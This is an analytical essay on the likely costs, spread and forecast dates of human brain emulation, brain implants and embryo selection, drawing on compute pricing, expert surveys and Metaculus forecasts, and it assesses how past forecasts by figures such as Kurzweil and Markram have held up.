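Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, and could cost ten times more. Part of that would pay for research that wouldn't need to be repeated for later customers. For example, Binder's 2026 memo estimates that learning the brain's update rules would cost about $100 million if a million measurements are enough, and $5–10 billion if a hundred million are needed. If researchers can work out how a person's genes alter the rules, adapting them to a new customer should be cheap. Otherwise, each customer might need new experiments on neurons with genes similar to theirs.

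These sums are large for neuroscience, where work on brain emulation receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but small for the AI industry. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projects that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. At that rate, $40 billion is about two weeks' spending. Someone could already afford to develop the method, but no one has yet had a strong enough reason to.

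### The price of a scan

Binder estimates that scanning one human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion, because it would take a single microscope 190,000 years. If engineers can combine expansion microscopy with faster optics, the scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. Schons extrapolates to about $100 billion for the first human wiring map and tens of billions for each later one, at current equipment prices. An emulation needs such a map, yet his estimate for the whole emulation is lower, so he must be assuming that scanning will get cheaper by the 2040s.

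Most of the $4 billion buys microscopes, which a scanning plant could reuse. If they last four or five years and the plant scans one brain a year, each scan uses up nearly $1 billion of equipment. Preparing the tissue also takes 1.8 to 3 million hours of work, which adds $90–150 million at $50 an hour. Mass production might cut the price of the microscopes to that of their parts, and a scan would then cost roughly $250–550 million plus chemicals. If building the model requires many rounds of staining, each round adds to the cost.

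At those prices, the customers would come from the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. Employers in Hanson's scenario can spread the cost of one scan over many copies, but a person who wants to be uploaded has to pay for a whole scan. Scanning capacity would also be scarce, because scanning a million people in ten years would take 1.6 billion microscopes, about one for every five people alive.

The cost of a scan would have to halve about 13 times to fall from $1 billion to $100,000, the price of a major operation in the United States. By Schons's figures, the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, or one halving every five years. At that pace, a $100,000 scan is nearly 70 years away. The cost of sequencing a genome fell much faster, from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, or one halving every 14 months. Scans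 would reach $100,000 in 16 years if their cost fell that quickly.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would mean that costs fall even faster than those of DNA sequencing did, for a few years. Scanning seems unlikely to keep up that pace. Engineers made sequencing cheap by shrinking the chemistry until one machine could read billions of DNA fragments at once, but expansion microscopy makes the tissue bigger. A human brain expanded twentyfold in each direction would fill almost ten cubic metres.

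### The price of running a mind

An emulation has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, even while most of the synapses are idle. Binder's estimate implies 20 to 30 bytes for each synapse, to record its strength, its connections and its recent activity. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to between 3 and 5 petabytes, or millions of gigabytes. The number of chips is then

chips = total memory ÷ memory per chip.

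An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill about 40,000 to 60,000 of them. Binder's range is 10,000 to 40,000. The lower numbers depend on engineers being able to delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model. At $2 an hour per chip, running the emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

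That $2 rate is already out of date. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October transaction price at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53. At $2.74, the same emulation costs about $55,000 an hour. By late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

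Newer chips have more memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists 288 gigabytes for Nvidia's B300, so about 5,600 B300s could replace 20,000 H100s. This would make the emulation cheaper only if a B300 rents for less than 3.6 times as much as an H100.

Very few uploaded people could run at once. If the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, 1% of them could run about 20 people. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which could run 75 people if it did nothing else. Both estimates are rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100s by the number of operations they perform, not by their memory capacity.

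An upload who couldn't afford to run continuously could pause. Storing 3.5 petabytes with a commercial cloud service costs about $70,000 a month, less than the cost of two hours of running time. A hundred uploads could take turns on the chips needed to run one, each living through three to four days for every year that passed outside.

### How fast the price could fall

The running cost has to halve about 9.6 times to fall from $40,000 an hour to $50. That takes about 10 years if it halves every year and 19 if it halves every two years. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how large a working emulation will be.

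According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which halves the price of a given amount of computing every 1.7 years. Epoch's long-run figure is about 30% a year, or one halving every 2.6 years. The table applies these rates to emulations of different sizes.

| Price halves every | Years to reach $50 from $4,000 (ten times smaller) | From $40,000 (central estimate) | From $40 million (a thousand times larger) |
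|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.7 years | 11 | 16 | 33 |
| 2 years | 13 | 19 | 39 |
| 2.6 years | 16 | 25 | 51 |

Simplifying the model of each neuron would save little, because the synapses take up most of the memory. Schons's estimate for the simplest possible neurons is also 20,000 chips. To save a lot of money, engineers would have to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, as AI companies do with large language models. If the smaller network needed a thousandth of the hardware, it would cost $40 an hour today. But it would have learned only to match the emulation's outputs, so this cheaper version of a customer might be only a simulation.

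Even at $50 an hour, running an upload continuously would be expensive, at $438,000 a year. At $1 an hour, it would cost $8,760 a year, less than the United States spends on health care per person, and a government could consider paying for everyone. Falling from $40,000 an hour to $1 would take 15.3 halvings, or 26 years at one halving every 1.7 years.

Electricity also has to get cheaper, or the chips have to use much less of it. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. Twenty thousand H100s would therefore need about 28 megawatts at full load, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, 28 megawatts would cost roughly $2,200 an hour.

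How much running costs matter depends on when uploading arrives. If the first human emulation works in the late 2040s, chips will have had two decades to improve, and running it could be affordable from the start. Sandberg's overshoot measures the same effect. If AI makes uploading possible around 2030, the price will have halved only about twice, and a year of life as an upload will still cost roughly $80 million. The fastest route to uploading is therefore the one that the fewest people could afford at first, unless AI also makes computing cheap.

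### Would an AI boom make uploads cheap?

Running uploads of one person in a thousand, or eight million people, would take about 4,000 times the world's 2026 stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would be large enough in seven or eight years. But AI spending is already close to 1% of world output, and Epoch AI expects frontier companies could keep up their recent growth only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

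Emulations would also need a lot of memory, the scarcest part of an AI chip. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025. Demand for the fast memory in these chips exceeded supply in early 2026, and Epoch AI reported that prices spiked. A trend in operations per dollar may therefore overstate how quickly emulation gets cheaper.

An AI boom could even keep the price of running an upload high. By Binder's figures, the 20,000 chips that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If each copy did work worth $20 an hour, the chips' owner would give up $25,000 to $50,000 an hour to host the upload. The rent would fall only once chips were so plentiful that another AI worker added little. An AI-driven economy might well reach that point, and anyone who owned part of it would have grown much richer in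 the meantime. People without those investments would have to wait for the rent to fall or for a government to pay.

### What implants and embryo selection cost

Patients in Neuralink's trials don't pay for their implants. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the company expected each operation to cost it about $10,500, including parts, and planned to charge insurers around $40,000. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that Neuralink was telling investors to expect 20,000 operations a year by 2031 and $1 billion in revenue, which works out to $50,000 per operation. The buyers would be patients, with insurers or health services paying most of the bill.

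A healthy buyer would pay out of pocket, and probably more than once. If each implant lasts five years, having one for 50 years would take ten operations and cost $500,000 at Neuralink's projected price. At 20,000 operations a year, the company would need 50 years to reach its first million people. Giving a billion people an implant within a decade would take 100 million operations a year, about a third as many as surgeons now perform in total.

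The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that embryo selection cost about $6,000 at Nucleus Genomics and up to $50,000 at Herasight, and described many buyers as Silicon Valley parents. An IVF cycle in the United States adds around $20,000. For a gain of three IQ points, a fertile couple would pay at least $26,000, or almost $9,000 per point. A couple already having IVF would pay about $2,000 per point at Nucleus.

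Many middle-class families in rich countries can afford that, so embryo selection is the only route not limited mainly by money. The larger burden is on the mother, who has to take hormone injections and have her eggs collected under sedation. If egg donors or stem cells made that unnecessary, demand could rise sharply. The stronger methods that Benson-Tilsen hopes for have no price yet because nobody can perform them.

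### How earlier technologies spread

| Technology | First sold or used | Price since then | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones like the iPhone | 2007 | Basic models now cost under $100 | More than half the world's people by 2023 |
| Personal genome sequencing | 2007 | From $350,000 to a few hundred dollars | Well under 1% of people |
| IVF | 1978 | About the same after inflation | 2.6% of US births in 2023 |
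| Cochlear implants | 1984 | Still tens of thousands of dollars | About a million people by 2022 |

The spread of smartphones supports Kurzweil's expectation that unequal access will last only ten or fifteen years. The Pew Research Center found that ownership among American adults rose from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019. But smartphones may be a poor guide to how quickly brain implants would spread, because a phone is useful from the first day and doesn't require surgery.

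IVF is a closer comparison for anything that involves a clinic. An American cycle cost about $5,000 in the mid-1980s, or around $15,000 in today's money, and it costs no less today despite four decades of better technique. IVF accounts for a small share of births largely because most couples don't need it, but price matters too. Israel pays for IVF for nearly every woman under 45 until she has two children, and its share of births from IVF is about twice the American one.

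A falling price isn't enough either. Genome sequencing became about a thousand times cheaper, yet most people have never bought it, because the results seldom change what a healthy person does. Embryo selection for three IQ points could have the same problem. Cochlear implants are plainly useful, and rich countries usually pay for them, but after forty years they have reached only a small minority of the people who could benefit. An enhancement would spread like the smartphone only if it were obviously useful and cheap to install, and no method of enhancing a living adult is yet both.

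### Subsidies, bans and rivalry

A government could afford to offer embryo selection to everyone. At $26,000 per birth, covering the roughly 3.6 million births in the United States each year would cost about $94 billion, around a tenth of the country's spending on public schools. The government might not recover that cost. Economists who study lead poisoning typically value one IQ point at about $20,000 in lifetime earnings. A gain of three points would then be worth $60,000 to the child, but if the government collected a third of that in tax, it would recover only $20,000 of the $26,000 it spent.

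Health systems mostly pay to restore abilities, so a subsidy is harder to get for enhancement than for treatment. China has started to build a payment system for implants anyway. In 2025, Hubei province set the hospital fee for implanting a brain–computer interface at 6,552 yuan, about $900, not counting the device. That summer, seven government departments published a plan to build an internationally competitive brain–computer interface industry by 2030. International competition could lower prices for everyone, as it did with solar panels.

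Rivalry with other states could also lead a government to enhance only a small group of people. In 2020, the French armed forces' ethics committee approved research on "augmented soldiers", including implants that might improve mental performance. A government that wanted better scientists or officers would not need to enhance the whole population, and might prefer to keep the method secret.

Bans tend to raise the price of a procedure without ending it. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score, but in December 2025 the Guardian reported that some patients were using data protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States. This route is open to a couple with $50,000 and good legal advice, but not to one that depends on the National Health Service. A weakly enforced ban can therefore let a few people get enhancement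 first, which many of its supporters want to prevent.

A ban on uploading might be easier to enforce, at least at first, because it would be hard to hide a plant with 16,000 microscopes or the data centre that would run the uploaded minds.

### How many people want it

In 2021, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about a brain chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Twenty percent said they would probably or definitely want one, the same share that Diamandis finds when he asks his audiences about connecting to the cloud. In the Pew survey, 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 57% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor.

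Embryo selection is more popular. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF and could select embryos free of charge to improve a child's chance of attending a top college. About 38% were more likely than not to do it, and 28% said the same of gene editing. Demand would presumably be lower at $6,000, and lower still among couples who would have to start IVF just to use it.

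Nobody has comparable evidence for uploading, but cryonics gives a hint of how many people might buy it. For $28,000 to about $220,000, often paid through life insurance, a person can arrange to have their body frozen in the hope that someone will revive or upload them. Tens of millions of people could afford this, but only a few thousand have signed up, and companies have preserved fewer than a thousand since 1967. Many of those who could afford it but haven't signed up probably doubt that revival will ever work, so a successful upload could change their minds. The surgery or the scan would still put off some people who believed it would work.

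People who refuse enhancement may also change their minds as it spreads. Meyer and colleagues told some participants that 90% of people in their position would use the service and told others 10%, and those who heard the higher figure were more willing to use it. In Pew's survey, 60% expected people to feel pressure to get the brain chip if it became common. Parents may feel this pressure most strongly, because a child who isn't enhanced will have to compete with classmates who are.

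## How reliable the forecasts are

Nobody will face that pressure until a method works, and most predictions of when one will work come from people with a theory or a project to defend. Surveys and forecasting sites draw on larger groups. Two of them give central dates of 2073 and 2125 for human emulation, later than Kurzweil's or Sandberg's, but neither date is very reliable.

### What neuroscientists expect

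Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three of them had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents estimated when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human, giving for each the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident it would have happened. The median answers follow.

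| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for human emulation is about 60 years later than Sandberg's median, and the definition may explain part of the gap. Respondents had to imagine an emulation whose behaviour was indistinguishable from the original brain's, while Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic. The answer options were also coarse, with only 2125 between 2095 and 2150, so someone who expected 2112 would have picked 2125.

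The survey also asked whether emulation is possible in theory. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that researchers could build an emulation with an animal's long-term memories if they had a perfect structural map of its brain but recordings of activity only from other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates. The median respondent gave a 90% chance of a human emulation by 2200, but only a 62% chance that one could work even with far more data than anyone could collect from a person. The two medians may describe different people, but many respondents probably assumed that emulation is possible when they answered the question about dates. If so, the 50% chance of a human emulation by 2125 depends on that assumption, and the overall chance by then is closer to 30%.

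A median can also obscure disagreement. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 41%, but few respondents gave an estimate near it. Respondents also tended to assume that their peers agreed with them, so a neuroscientist who says what "the field" thinks about this may be reporting a personal view.

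Only 12% of the engram researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, although the survey paid $20 to $75. The low response rate is less of a concern than it might be, because the invitation mentioned only memory, so people with strong opinions about uploading had no special reason to answer.

### Surveys of people closer to the subject

Kendziorra and McKenzie also worked on *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, a 2025 survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains. Of the 46 people invited, 22 responded. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. Fourteen of them expected emulation to arrive before any other way of reviving people.

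That 62% has no date. The questionnaire told respondents to assume that civilisation and the preservation companies survive, and that technology develops as far as it ever will. The practitioners were still more optimistic than the neuroscientists, who gave 40% for a brain preserved under ideal conditions. Many real patients waited hours for preservation while their brains deteriorated. McKenzie and the other organisers admit that people who choose this work are probably more hopeful about it than most scientists. But the practitioners were cautious about freezing people and reviving them in their own bodies. Fourteen of 20 wouldn't be 90% confident of that until after 2100, if ever.

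*Futures with Digital Minds* gives much earlier dates, but they are for the first digital mind, which need not be an upload. In February and March 2025, its 67 experts estimated when a computer would first have experiences and at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. Their median probabilities were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. They thought the first digital mind would most likely come from machine learning, and gave a median probability of only 15% that it would be a brain simulation, which could be of an animal.

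These results depended heavily on which experts were asked. Researchers who specialise in digital minds put the chance of a digital mind existing by 2040 at about 50%, while the seven professional forecasters in the sample put it at 15%. The exact size of the gap is unreliable with so few forecasters, but a gap in this direction is plausible because people who think digital minds are likely are also more likely to study them.

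### What Metaculus users expect

Anyone can post a forecast on Metaculus, and the site scores it once the answer is known. The figures in the table are from late 2025 and 2026. The last column shows the range that forecasters think has a 50% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will uploading happen before AGI? | 92 | 0.5% | |
| Will it have happened five years after AGI? | 85 | 4.5% | |
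| Will emulation be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | 434 | 1% | |
| When will a human brain first be emulated in full? | 173 | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
| If that happens by 2100, how many people will be uploaded in the busiest five years? | 52 | 94,000 | 649 to 17 million |
| If digital people exist five years after AGI, how many will there be? | 35 | 375,000 | 659 to 377 million |
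| What will an hour of the first emulation's experience cost? | 41 | $5,306 | $90 to $236,000 |

The first two forecasts both stood at 1% in November 2025. Since then, the forecast for uploading before AGI has halved, while the forecast for *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024) has more than quadrupled. Both changes make sense if people now expect AGI sooner and expect it to do more. But only nine forecasters joined the second question in that time, so a few enthusiasts could account for some of the rise.

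In the same month, Metaculus users gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI, so they are not generally sceptical about what AI could do for biology. Their confidence is strange given their doubts about uploading, because showing that a treatment adds decades to people's lives could take decades. Either the 65% is too high, or users expect regulators and patients to accept much weaker evidence.

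The forecast of 375,000 digital people is consistent with a 1% or 4.5% chance of uploading, because Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people, what will be* (2024) covers only futures in which digital people exist. If they have a 1% chance of existing by then, the median forecast for their number across all futures is zero.

Taking an average instead of a median gives an absurd answer. The forecasters put a 3.2% chance on more than ten quadrillion digital people, if there are any. Multiplying ten quadrillion by that 3.2%, and by the 1% chance that there are any, gives more than three trillion expected people, nearly all from a scenario that the forecasters consider extremely unlikely. The middle half of the forecasts is more useful, but it runs from 659 to 377 million, so these forecasters have little idea whether early digital people would be few or many. The median was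 146,000 in December 2024, when only 23 people had answered.

Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100, what is* (2019) is a better guide to who would be uploaded, because it forecasts how many people would be uploaded. The median has varied between about 75,000 and 94,000, or roughly one person in 100,000. Even the top of the middle range, 17 million, is 0.2% of humanity. These forecasters therefore expect a few-first scenario for this century. The deadline may be part of the reason, since an emulation that first worked in 2095 would leave five years for uploading to spread.

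The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In the table, forecasters give emulation a one-in-four chance by 2042. They also expect the first general AI in November 2030 and consider uploading within five years of AGI, which would usually mean by about 2035, very unlikely. Together, these figures put about 20 percentage points of probability between 2035 and 2042, but only 25 points in the following three decades. Forecasters may think AI will either make emulation possible quickly or not help much, but it is more likely that different people answered the questions at different times. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is due to resolve in 2300, so nobody has a strong incentive to update an old answer.

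The cost forecast has a similar problem. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour now and the price of computing halves every 2.6 years, it will cost about 14 cents an hour in 2073. Forecasters expect $5,306. They may think that emulation needs tens of thousands of times more computing than Binder estimates, or that chips will stop getting cheaper, or they may never have compared their two answers.

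Some prediction markets are too small to provide much evidence. *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* gives a 38% probability, far higher than the neuroscientists' dates imply, but it uses play money and has seven traders.

### Do forecasters pick dates they will live to see?

In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to escape death by uploading. She had collected every public forecast of uploading she could find and compared the date each one predicted with the year the forecaster would turn 70. The two matched in each case. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope in people who wrote about other technologies. In The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, combined the two observations into a law that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology are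 due to come true within their lifetimes.

The evidence for the law is poor. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. Kelly gathered a new set of predictions about the Singularity, and only half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming everyone would live to 100.

A larger set of predictions about human-level AI did not confirm the Maes-Garreau law. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and how many years away they thought AI was. If people were choosing dates near the end of their lives, older people would have predicted much shorter waits.

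But AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone's life, whereas uploading might, so the bias could affect forecasts of uploading but not of AI. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey offers some evidence against a bias in uploading forecasts. Its median date of 2125 is too late for nearly all the respondents to benefit. Older respondents were also slightly less confident that a preserved brain keeps its memories, although they have the most to gain from believing it. However, the respondents were ordinary neuroscientists, and Maes was talking about people who had chosen to predict uploading in public.

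The pattern is mixed among those people. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, and Sandberg would be 92 in 2064, so both could possibly live to see the dates they forecast. Hanson expects to miss the em economy, and Rahnev would be shocked if uploading worked within a century. Even a strong pattern would not prove wishful thinking, because people who expect to live to see uploading have more reason to spend years writing about it.

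There is better evidence for another habit, which is predicting that a technology will arrive in about 20 years. Of the 95 AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. That is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that the predictor may have retired before anyone can check. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* argues that Armstrong and Sotala's paper probably mislabelled which predictions came from experts. This undermines the paper's claim that experts and amateurs guess alike, but not the overall count. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, falls in the same range. Kurzweil's forecast doesn't show this habit, because he has kept to 2045 since it was 40 years away.

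### Kurzweil's score

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 that he had published in the 1990s. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His supporters often quote an accuracy of 86%, which counts the first two groups as correct.

He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought fair because his book had made predictions by decade. He also interpreted his predictions loosely. He counted the prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as true partly because people carried devices in their shirt pockets. When he assessed his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, he counted music players and cameras as computers.

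Outside assessors have been much harsher. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), they judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 about evenly right and wrong, which is respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead. They judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be strongly wrong. Thirty-four volunteers assessed the 2019 predictions, and most of them worked through all 105.

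Vague wording can lower a forecaster's score as well as raise it. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that readers who misunderstand a prediction are in effect scoring a random one, and most random predictions are false. The score also depends on how strict the reader is. One commenter who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil at 10–20%, but a more lenient reader would have said over half. So 86% is too high, but there is no single correct figure to replace it.

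The kinds of mistakes Kurzweil made are more informative than his score. Another commenter, who had graded both sets, thought he did much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he expected too much change. That is a reason to doubt his forecast of brain–cloud links, which need both hardware and biology to advance.

One of his medical forecasts is close to its deadline. At a congress in New York in June 2013, he said that in less than 15 years science would "probably" start adding more than a year to life expectancy every year (Dillow and Krasnove, 2013, *This is what the world will look like In 2045*). That gives him until 2028, or 2033 on the looser version he gave in the same talk. There is no sign of the change so far. American life expectancy was 78.8 years in 2013 and about 79 in 2024.

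### Promises to build a brain

In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". In 2013, the European Union backed the Human Brain Project, which he led, with a planned €1 billion over a decade. Dillow and Krasnove wrote at the time that the project aimed to create the first full simulation of a human brain on supercomputers.

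Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's direction and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. His team's best-known result, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex; a human brain has 2.8 million times as many. The European project ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases and a shared computing platform but no simulated human brain.

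The Fudan team ran a model with 86 billion neurons in 2022, only three years after Markram's deadline. If "a simulated human brain" means a network of the right size, his forecast was nearly right. But the team guessed most of the network's wiring, and the model didn't think or remember. A forecast of a "simulated brain" is almost impossible to check unless the forecaster specifies what the simulation must be able to do.

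The 2045 Initiative set more specific goals. Its founder, the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov, wanted people to control humanoid robots with their thoughts by 2020 and a human brain to be living inside a robot body by 2025. Neither happened, though a few paralysed volunteers have used implants to control robotic arms. The next goal is to move a personality into an artificial brain by 2035. In 2013, Itskov thought a thriving immortality industry could exist by 2033. He was 32 then and would be about 64 in 2045, so the 2045 date fits the Maes–Garreau law.

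These two projects are famous partly because they failed so publicly, so judging by them would overstate how often such forecasts go wrong. Both also took their dates from a funding period or a founder's ambition rather than a worked-out sequence of steps, a problem that Schons's plan mostly avoids. The geneticist George Church, who spoke at Itskov's congress, complained that Itskov's plan was "not a real road map".

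### What AI's progress changes

Recent forecasts about AI, by contrast, have tended to expect too little progress. METR, for example, found that the length of tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the trend people were citing in mid-2025. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", steady work that planners can schedule, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

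The speed-up is a strong reason to doubt confident forecasts that a software problem will take decades. An AI working on a proof or a program can test an idea immediately and try again, so even problems that need insight may be solved quickly. The parts of enhancement that allow such rapid testing include tracing neurons, decoding signals from implants and finding better algorithms for emulation.

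The mouse wiring map shows how much such progress can shorten a project. The 2023 plan would have taken 17 years. According to Schons, imaging alone would have kept 20 electron microscopes running for about five of those years. Schons's new total for the whole project is also about five years. The match is partly a coincidence, because the new plan uses different microscopes, but it is what one would expect if AI removed most of the correction work and left the physical work in place.

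Progress in AI is much weaker evidence about steps that depend on tissue, surgery or children growing up. Software can replace a laboratory experiment if there is enough data to learn from. Kurzweil's supporters could cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes that once took biologists months or years of laboratory work to find. It learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had taken half a century to build. No such archive exists for how synapses change, and building one would itself take laboratory work.

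AI could also bring forward the neuroscientists' forecast of 2125, as it could Rahnev's. The survey question didn't ask respondents to assume anything about AI, and they answered in 2024, before most of the recent surprises in AI.

Armstrong and Sotala also reviewed research on when experts can be trusted, and prompt feedback was one of the most important conditions. Forecasters of emulation have had almost none, but they may soon get some. Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish by 2034 at the latest, while the median neuroscientist gave only a 10% chance that anyone would have emulated even a worm by 2035. A worm may be harder to record than a fly, so they could both be right. But if a faithful fly emulation exists by 2034, the neuroscientists' date for human emulation will look far too late. Schons's date for humans will look far too early if there is still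 no fly in the 2040s.
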